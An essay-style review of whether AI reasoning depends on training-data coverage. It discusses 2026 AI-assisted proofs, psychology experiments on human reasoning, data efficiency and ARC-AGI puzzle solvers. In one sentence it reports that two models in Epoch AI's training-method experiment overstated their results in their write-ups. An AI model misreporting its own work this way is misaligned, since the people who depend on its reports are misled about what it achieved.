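Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, tried to separate new devices from reused tools in 38 of the 372 groups of problems in OpenAI's October release. Xie classified the matrix argument as new for a proof about ω, but listed Strassen's theory, Bini's interpolation and several other parts as reused. Xie also identified a 2026 paper by Alman and Li as an uncited template for the argument, although they had applied it only to a different family of bounds. These verdicts are provisional because they come from AI readings and literature searches, which can miss a precedent. Outsiders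 also can't tell whether OpenAI's model had seen Alman and Li's paper.

The upper bound still allowed the exponent to be 2, as expected. Amanov and colleagues proved that these ingredients can't take the bound below 9/4, but another method might have. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can take it below 9/4. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the number of multiplications must exceed n² by a constant factor, which doesn't change the exponent.

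Maier says the new lower bound is proved by contradiction. If an algorithm beat 9/4, applying it repeatedly would compress certain networks of calculations that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually shrink below a minimum that the proof establishes separately, using companion papers OpenAI released on the same day. Some of the proof's ingredients were therefore new, machine-generated results that no earlier corpus could have contained.

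The model proved that ω is not 2, even though its corpus was full of papers in which researchers expected ω to be 2. This rules out a crude version of the sceptical view, in which a model can only repeat the views in its sources. But a checker would reject every attempted proof that ω is 2, however confident its wording, so the unexpected answer may be due to exact checking as much as to the model's independence from the corpus.

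### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), this would give the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had drawn on decades of earlier research to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI released a proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts worked through that proof. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis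 with Claude.

The proof was released as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independent checking programs accepted it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

The proof clearly draws on much earlier proofs of a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of these, by Stepanov, counts points by constructing a function that is zero several times over at each of them. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, so the more often it is zero at each point, the fewer points there can be. Differentiating a polynomial makes its repeated zeros easy to detect, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

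Alpöge and Claude's proof replaces this repetition with theta lifts, an established operation that converts one kind of highly symmetric function into another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes chains of about √x such lifts for a sum over primes up to x. It divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. The estimate also draws on Galois representations and on bounds from Iwasawa theory, both large existing subjects. The use of such long chains in place of repeated zeros seems to be new. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting their length.

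It is hard to say how much of the discovery to credit to the model. Alpöge had prepared to work on the problem since he was a student, and by his account he found the two ideas and the setting in which to combine them. Claude then went well beyond what he could have done himself. Alpöge had also recognised a simpler form of Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's AI-generated results. The discovery is good evidence of what a model can do when working with an expert, but weaker evidence of what it can do with its pretraining knowledge alone.

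Tao's earlier predictions make the result more informative. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, Tao said that the problem was still beyond AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could.

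Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, which surprised expert players when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. The two comparisons are compatible, since a deep search can find a move that nobody expected. The proof may also fit the second part of Tao's March prediction, if mathematicians come to regard the link between Stepanov's method and chains of theta lifts as a new connection. Tao was wrong to predict that current AI could not find it.

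### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at some research tasks when the answers were new to them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, though neither fully solved the task.

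The newer models may have done better because they knew about the method or because they were stronger in general. Researchers could test this by giving the older models a description of the method, and giving the newer models an equally difficult task based on a method published after their training ended. If the older models caught up and the newer ones did worse, knowledge would be the better explanation. Even so, knowing about the method wasn't enough for the newer models to finish the original task.

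The human standard was also high, because Epoch chose a method that had succeeded. Most researchers trying to improve AI training presumably don't produce anything as good within a fixed budget. The experiment shows that these two models fell far short of a successful human invention, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have been hard to satisfy because the research was their own. Still, the agents managed the engineering, which they could test by running the code, but did poorly at deciding what the experiments showed, which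 no program could check.

Chollet and colleagues' second condition, on feedback, explains these failures better than their first, on knowledge. Missing knowledge is an unconvincing explanation because AI research has an enormous public literature, much of which describes how people improved earlier methods. The larger difference from mathematics is in the feedback. Lean can determine whether a proof is correct, whereas a training experiment costs money and gives a noisy result, and no software can determine whether a research conclusion is sound. The amount of effort may also matter, since OpenAI used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

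### The 1911 test

A cleaner test would use a corpus that ends before a known discovery. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Einstein completed that theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in November 1915.

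Most of the ideas behind general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had argued in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry in 1908. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity should bend starlight, but he got half of what general relativity predicts.

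The task would therefore resemble the matrix and Riemann problems in that the parts were in the literature and someone still had to find the right way to combine them. But the model would get less feedback. Mercury's orbit offers one good numerical check, which a 1913 draft of the theory failed by giving about 18 arcseconds. An author can also adjust a wrong theory to produce the right number, so the model would need to judge theories by more than their agreement with one observation.

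The test would be hard to run fairly. A wrongly dated document or a later edition with a modern introduction could reveal the answer. Later training could also reveal it if a modern model wrote practice problems for the 1911 system, because that model would have been trained on general relativity and its problems might steer the system toward the theory. The researchers also know the theory, and just asking whether gravity might be geometrical would reveal one of its main ideas.

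If a model trained only on text from before 1911 derived general relativity, that would be strong evidence that a model can make a major scientific discovery from earlier knowledge, although a sceptic could still say that physics in 1911 was a well-documented field. A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today, so the model might lack general ability rather than inventiveness. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to derive general relativity, so a model's failure would not by itself show a difference between AI and people.

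### The invention gap

Those who think the 2026 proofs refute the bound argue that the corpus contained neither the answers nor some of the decisive steps. They are right if coverage means that the corpus contains the exact solution procedures. Nobody appears to have previously published the chain of theta lifts that replaced Stepanov's repeated zeros, or the separation step as a route to faster matrix multiplication. On that strict reading, the claim fails unless procedures are described so loosely that "prove new theorems from old ones" counts as a single procedure.

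Defenders reply that these are the fields where the claim predicts success, because mathematicians have published their methods for centuries and a checker can test each new attempt. Xie's survey of OpenAI's release partly supports this reply. OpenAI's model repeatedly used established theorems in new settings. To settle a long-standing question about an algebraic object called Thompson's group F, for example, it used a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least a certain distance. Xie found no earlier use of that theorem for this problem. In another case, the finished paper never cited a piece of related earlier work, but the summary of the model's reasoning named it six times, so the model had evidently taken it into account.

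ARC Prize takes a similar position. Faisal reports that its organisers see the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They compare the abilities involved to those that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. They say the remaining weakness is the "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test this gap, and they hope to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

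The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to real discoveries. The identity behind the 9/4 bound is new compared with earlier identities, but not compared with Bini's general scheme. Xie found nothing on the scale of a new foundational theory in the 38 groups of problems, which supports ARC Prize's view if invention means work at that level. But very few human mathematicians have ever produced such a theory, so we would learn little from that standard about how AI differs from people in general.

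Before November, a leading mathematician thought the Riemann hypothesis probably needed new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Now that a proof exists, it is easy to see known ingredients in it and conclude the problem was closer to existing knowledge than anyone had realised. One can do this with almost any discovery, so sceptics would have to say in advance which problems known ideas can't solve. This is easier with an artificial test than in mathematics, because the test's designers can include a concept they have good reason to think is new. They would still have to show that developers had not trained their models on many similar exercises in inventing concepts.

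## How far human reasoning depends on knowledge

Chollet and colleagues contrast AI with human reasoning, which they say is "not similarly bound to knowledge". Psychologists have studied a related question since the 1960s by giving people problems that share a logical structure but differ in subject matter. If people reasoned independently of what they know, they would do about equally well on all of them. In people, coverage means what someone has learned about a subject or type of problem, plus anything relevant that is innate.

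### Four cards and a rule

The best-known of these problems is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't matter, since the rule allows even numbers behind consonants.

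Only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got this right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021). Almost half chose A and 4, and a third chose only A. Some turned over the 7, found an A, and still insisted that the 7 was unnecessary. Even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of such problems in a study cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022).

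In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards showed a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. The problem has the same structure, but Nautilus reports that 75% of people solved it by choosing the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments of this kind. Among the four most common answers, the correct one made up 19% for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules, such as those about travel, and 64% for deontic rules, which are about what people must or may do. These figures somewhat overstate how often people solved the task because they leave out rarer wrong answers. Everyday rules helped much less than deontic rules, so a familiar subject doesn't explain most of the improvement.

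Griggs and Cox thought that people solved the drinking-age problem by remembering cases of underage drinking. Cosmides (1989) tested this explanation in *The logic of social exchange* with rules from invented cultures, such as a rule that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one type of story, cassava root was a scarce privilege that men earned by getting the tattoo. In the other, the rule only described who ate what, and the story suggested that tattooed men might live where the root was available. About 75% of the Harvard students solved the problem with the first type of story and about 25% with the second, although none of them could have remembered anyone breaking the cassava rule.

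Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that any man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Logically, one should now check the men with tattoos and the men who don't eat the root. Someone looking for cheats would still check the men who eat the root and the men without tattoos. Cosmides reports that people tended to choose the potential cheats, as she had predicted. They therefore weren't applying a general rule of logic, even when they gave the logically correct answer to the original version.

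Cosmides argues that natural selection gave people a specialised ability to detect cheating. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed instead that people learn general patterns for permissions from experience. In their experiment, 61% of people solved a problem whose rule set an unspecified precondition for an unspecified action, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objects that everyone has met countless rules about preconditions, so the problem could have brought many memories to mind. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) later replicated people's better performance on her social rules in a series of experiments with 760 people, but a replication can't show whether the ability is innate or learned.

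Part of the advantage may have little to do with knowledge. Ragni and colleagues point out that the deontic versions change the task. The police officer assumes the rule is in force and looks for people who break it, whereas Wason's students had to find out whether the rule was true. The first task may be easier whatever the rule is about.

The cassava experiment still counts against the idea that people apply one general method of reasoning to every subject. It also shows that they don't need to know the particular facts if they can already reason about that kind of situation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar limit in models, which depend on the kind of reasoning being familiar rather than the task.

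### Believable conclusions

Knowledge can also make an invalid argument seem valid. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives two arguments of the same form. In the first, all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. In the second, all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Both are invalid, because other things also need water and oxygen. But the first is much more tempting because we already know that roses are flowers.

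Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured this temptation, which psychologists call belief bias. They told people to judge only whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Averaged over three experiments, people accepted these shares of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
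| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, people accepted arguments with believable conclusions 47 percentage points more often than arguments with unbelievable ones, and valid arguments 32 points more often than invalid ones. Even when the conclusions were unbelievable, people accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones.

This bias may be sensible outside the laboratory. Someone who hears a seemingly good argument for an absurd conclusion can usually infer that a premise is false, even without knowing which one. The experimenters had asked people to ignore this kind of evidence.

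People can set their beliefs aside more easily in some situations than in others. Dias and Harris (1988), in *The effect of make-believe play on deductive reasoning*, gave young children premises such as "all cats bark". The children more often drew the logical conclusion about a particular cat when the experimenter presented the premises as part of a make-believe game. Even young children can therefore reason from premises that contradict what they know, but these children needed help to see that the experimenter wanted them to.

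### Experts and analogies

Much of chess players' skill depends on stored patterns, even though they seem to reason about positions they have never seen. In *Perception in chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. On the first attempt to rebuild a position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others.

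The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as a unit. Later studies found that stronger players have a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. The experiment measured memory rather than the quality of moves, so it doesn't show that a master can't reason about a strange position. But it shows that experts gain a lot from coverage, and that the gain can be specific to the kinds of position they know.

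One test of whether human reasoning moves freely between subjects is how readily people apply a solution from one subject to another. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical problem solving*, tested this with a medical problem. A doctor can destroy a tumour with rays, but rays that are strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one person in ten finds this solution without help.

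Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a whole army, so the general sends small groups along different roads to meet at the fortress. Roughly 30% of people who had read such a story then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters suggested using the story, roughly 75% solved it.

So about half of the people in this experiment could use the story but didn't think to. *KnowledgeBerg* found a similar failure in models, which often had the facts they needed but didn't recognise that the question depended on them. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reports that transfer is easier when people compare several examples. In one study she reviews, students who received more prompts to compare worked solutions were less likely to choose a method based on a mathematics problem's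 superficial topic. Language models also solved more problems when prompted to write their own related examples first, though the improvement wasn't always large.

### Reasoning with little specific knowledge

Some human abilities appear so early that experience can have contributed little to them. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that people are born with separate systems for representing objects, the actions of others, number and space. Much of the evidence relies on infants looking longer at events they don't expect. For example, after two dolls go behind a screen, five-month-olds look longer if the screen drops to show only one doll than if it shows two. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12.

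Infants have had months of experience by then, and a longer look may not mean that they reasoned. Experiments on newly hatched chicks, which also seem to keep track of hidden objects, suggest that such abilities don't need much visual experience. If Spelke and Kinzler are right, people start reasoning with some useful assumptions about the world already in place, and these count as knowledge even though they are innate.

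Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence seems to support Chollet and colleagues more directly. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence is the use of what one has learned. A typical test of fluid intelligence shows a grid of shapes with one missing and asks which shape completes the pattern. Scores on such tests tend to fall from early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into late middle age. These opposite trends would be hard to explain if problem-solving were only stored knowledge.

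But even fluid tests, which are meant to need little knowledge, can reflect the conditions in which people grow up. In *Massive IQ gains in 14 nations*, Flynn (1987) found that young Dutch men's scores on a test of this kind rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. Genes can't have changed enough in 30 years to explain this. Schooling may have made people more used to abstract problems, or changes in health and family size may have played a part. The rise doesn't mean that fluid ability is the same as knowledge.

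Researchers can use video games to measure how much people gain from ordinary visual knowledge. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, collects a key and reaches a door. The researchers told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They then changed how the game looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, and recruited a new group of 120 people for each version.

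| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures disguise platforms, ladders and empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
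| Plain objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

Hiding all the cues made people about 11 times slower, although the route to the door was the same. Their movements became almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. The most useful knowledge was very general. Expecting distinct objects to be worth investigating and similar-looking things to behave alike mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

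In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million for either version. The unfamiliar pictures kept people from using much of what they knew, but they still learned about 600 times faster than the program. However, they knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, and the experiment can't show how well they would have done without that knowledge. The program also had none of the general knowledge that a pretrained model has today.

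The lack of recognisable pictures in *ARC-AGI-3* may likewise be one reason why human testers failed so many of its games.

### The same problems for people and models

People do worse on unfamiliar material, as models do according to the graded reading. Testing whether people are less bound by knowledge than models requires comparing how much the performance of each drops without familiar content. Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written problems of three kinds to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

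In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both did well, whether or not the right answer was true in reality. On syllogisms, both were more accurate when logic agreed with belief, and they typically erred by accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. On Wason's task, both generally did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The models were mostly more accurate than the people, who overall did no better than picking two cards at random. Only the slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules, and they did not beat it on the arbitrary ones.

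People and models also tended to find the same syllogisms hard, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem. But they made different mistakes on Wason's task. People often chose the two cards the rule mentioned. Models did this less often, and more often chose a card the rule didn't apply to.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the similarity. Models may copy the errors in human writing, or they may learn to favour believable conclusions because most of the text they predict is believable. The second explanation could apply to people too, since the world they learn about is also mostly consistent with their beliefs. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites evidence that models learn a way of handling syllogisms that doesn't depend on content, but that this method is entangled with their knowledge of the world.

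Those models answered without a chain of thought. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) later gave 160 versions of Wason's task to newer open models, including some reasoning models. The rule contained a "not" in three-quarters of the problems. The human figures in the table come from Ragni and colleagues' results for abstract and deontic rules, so they are based on different problems and somewhat overstate how many people succeeded.

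| | Arbitrary rule | Rule about behaviour | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 64% | 45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 78% | 39 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 40% | 68% | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 60% | 99% | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 70% | 100% | 30 |

The reasoning models still did much better with rules about behaviour, but they also solved far more of the arbitrary problems than people usually do. Even with arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b chose both necessary cards at least 95% of the time. Most of its errors came from adding a card it didn't need, whereas most people leave out a card that could prove the rule false. Wason's task appears in many textbooks, though, so the models may have done better partly because their training data covered the procedure.

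Strong models now show almost no belief bias in logic. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The best four, including gpt-oss-20b, were right at least 97% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, and their accuracy was less than two percentage points higher when the two agreed.

Poddar and colleagues report gaps of up to 46.9 points for weaker models, but most of that gap probably isn't belief bias. They counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so most of their "conflict" problems were valid arguments and most of their "agreement" problems were invalid ones. Given their totals, a model that rejected every argument would get 78% of the agreement problems right and 26% of the conflict problems, a gap of 52 points without any influence of belief. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments.

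Longer reasoning doesn't remove every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that don't reason before answering. The reasoning models were not less biased in any family, and allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, resembled its human form. Four of the others were the opposite of the human bias in every model. *DERELAB* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested were biased towards their earlier beliefs when new evidence contradicted them, but that extended thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B.

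These experiments give no evidence that familiar content matters less to people than to models. In Khouja and colleagues' randomised trial, disguising linguistics puzzles also lowered the scores of people and reasoning models by about the same number of points. On short logical problems, today's best models depend less on content than most people do.

### Learning from new sentences

Anyone who learns that a planet is bigger than Jupiter can work out that Jupiter is smaller than that planet and that the planet is bigger than Earth. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) tested whether people and models generalise in this way after learning the same sentences. The sentences compared five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, who were ranked by imaginary skill at chess. Each sentence compared two neighbours in the ranking,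 and the names in each pair always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders.

After going through the sentences 20 times, people answered 90% of the test questions correctly if the ranking put Einstein above Presley, and 86% if it didn't. Han and McClelland also fine-tuned three open models with about 70 billion parameters, changing those parameters by training the models on the sentences. These models learned the original sentences perfectly but scored only 79% and 73% on the whole test. When the names appeared in reverse order, the models did no better than guessing.

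The comparison favours people a little, because Han and McClelland excluded the quarter of participants who hadn't learned the original sentences well enough. But the models had learned every sentence, so the exclusion can't explain why they failed when the names changed places.

When the prompt contained the sentences, the same models needed only two repetitions to pass 90% on the original statements, compared with about ten for people and about 35 for fine-tuning. They also generalised better than they did after fine-tuning, though not quite as well as people. The difference between people and fine-tuned models therefore has more to do with how models store new information than with whether they can reason about it.

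Many of the people turned the separate sentences into a single ranking without being told to, and those who did answered almost everything correctly. The models could match them when the prompt contained such a ranking, but didn't construct one on their own.

Developers may be able to train models to do something similar. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model write out what followed from new information. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data made the fine-tuned models generalise better. But the data still had to contain many inferences that a person might make without being asked.

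### How much people and models read

People seem to need far less data than language models to learn a language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Even someone who read for five hours a day at 250 words a minute would read only about 800 million words in 30 years.

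The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Much of the text is transcribed speech, with some children's books and other simple material. On the competition's tests, the first year's winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented easier text first, as parents might, but this rarely helped.

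A model can therefore learn most of English grammar from a childlike amount of text. But the tests mainly covered grammar and basic language understanding, and nobody has produced a BabyLM model that reasons like the leading systems. The first winners also went through their text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers later limited this to ten passes. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the amount of computation strongly predicted performance, so some of the apparent efficiency came from studying the same text for longer.

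Comparing children with models by word count alone may understate how much data children receive, because they also see, hear and touch things. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. The estimate assumes that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes per second. At one byte per second, the child would have received only about five times as much data as the models.

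Most of those bytes are repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason. In its second year, BabyLM added a category for models trained on images as well as text, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. This is only weak evidence that vision is useless, because current methods may not use it well and a child chooses what to look at and touch. But it shows that more sensory data doesn't automatically make language learning more efficient.

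The count also leaves out evolution, which tested different nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. One reply is that little of the resulting knowledge can fit into our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, and has to describe the whole body. A model with 70 billion parameters typically takes up 140 gigabytes. The genome can't contain anything like a library of facts and worked solutions.

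The genome could contain a very good learning method, though, and such a method might be short to describe. The storage figures also leave out the trial and error that went into finding it. A model's training count similarly leaves out decades of research into better architectures and algorithms. Chollet's definition treats innate knowledge as part of what a system starts with, so deciding whether people are more intelligent in his sense requires estimating how much evolution contributed. Evolution matters less for the practical question of how much new data a learner needs, because a newborn has already inherited the benefit.

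### The differences that remain

The difference in data holds up best against these objections. Even if one accepts the generous estimate for vision, a child learns to speak, and an adult learns a profession, from a tiny fraction of the amount of text a model trains on. However, this is a difference in how much data it takes to acquire abilities. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has computers for, so the large amount of training doesn't limit what the finished model can solve.

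People are also better at keeping what they learn from a few examples. Markson and Bloom (1997), in *Evidence against a dedicated system for word learning in children*, taught three- and four-year-olds in one session that an unfamiliar object was called a "koba". Many could still pick it out a month later. A language model can use a new word as soon as it appears in a prompt, but its parameters don't change, so the word is gone in the next conversation unless the software has saved it. Saved notes work well for many purposes, as the memory settings in *ARC-AGI-3* showed, but the model has to find and reread them. Han and McClelland's results suggest that models use the same information less flexibly when it is added to their parameters by ordinary fine-tuning.

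It is less clear that people transfer what they learn more broadly than models do. Han and McClelland's participants transferred new facts to reversed questions much better than fine-tuned models did, but there is less evidence that people transfer skills. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of training in chess, music and working memory, and found little sign that it improves other abilities when the comparison groups are good enough. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, few people applied the solution to a fortress problem to a tumour problem without a hint. Claude, by contrast, helped Alpöge apply a method from function fields to the Riemann hypothesis, which they proved in November 2026, though by Alpöge's account he had found the main ideas himself.

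To compare transfer fairly, researchers would teach people and models the same new skill from the same few examples, then test both on related tasks without hints. Han and McClelland did this for a ranking of five names, but nobody appears to have done it for a skill that takes weeks to learn.

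## Small networks and edited weights that reason with little stored knowledge

People have years of experience, and large language models have trained on trillions of words, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning needs a large store of knowledge. To test this, some researchers have built tiny networks with no language training and had them solve the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. Others have removed stored material from a language model and checked what it could still do. Coverage mostly means facts in the language model experiments, but the puzzles need no facts, so there it means the procedures that a system has practised or that its designers built in.

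### Compressing a single puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe a system called CompressARC. To solve each puzzle, it starts with a new network of 76,000 random parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles.

The method assumes that the shortest description of some data tends to capture the rule behind it. Suppose a programmer has to write a program that prints every grid in a puzzle, and may fill in the missing answer in any way. If every output is its input without the smaller shape, writing that rule once and applying it to each input takes less code than copying each output cell by cell. The shorter program will probably fill in the missing grid correctly too, because an exception for it would take extra code.

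Trying every possible program would take far too long, so CompressARC adjusts a neural network instead. Each training step has four parts:

1. The software draws a block of random numbers, z, from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread Σ.
2. The network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. The software estimates the length of the description, L.
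4. The training algorithm adjusts μ, Σ and the network's parameters to make L smaller.

The estimate is

$$L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\text{cross-entropy}.$$

The first term measures how much information z carries about the puzzle, and it is zero if z is pure noise. The cross-entropy measures how much more information is needed to correct the network's errors in the known grids. L doesn't include the missing grid, so the network can fill it in with whatever follows from the rest.

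The formula also leaves out the network's own parameters, which would take up as much space as 25 of the largest grids even at one bit each. CompressARC therefore only approximates a search for the shortest program.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the colour of a box depends on its position, such as red at the top and blue at the bottom. After 50 training steps, the network had copied the lines into its answer. After 200, it was filling the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and after 350 it had the right colours in the side boxes. By the end, z contained little except the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours, which is much how a person might describe the rule.

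CompressARC has no training data from other puzzles, but Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to help them design its network, which they describe as heavily engineered. The network treats all colours as interchangeable and all rotations and reflections as equivalent, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. A standard image-processing network that learned only from each puzzle's examples solved 0.75% of the puzzles. That network also had a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CompressARC's success comes from compression and how much from its design.

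The result shows that a system can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without any facts or practice if people build suitable assumptions into it. This is less surprising given that a hand-written program that searched through possible rules had already solved 40% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC scored 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

### Revising an answer many times

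In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network that scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its developers credited a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one handles the details. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this explanation by changing one part of the system at a time. On hidden puzzles, the original model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

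The two modules mattered little. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, came within about five percentage points of HRM at the same size. A loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for revision mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with many revisions scored over 15 points higher even with only one pass at test time.

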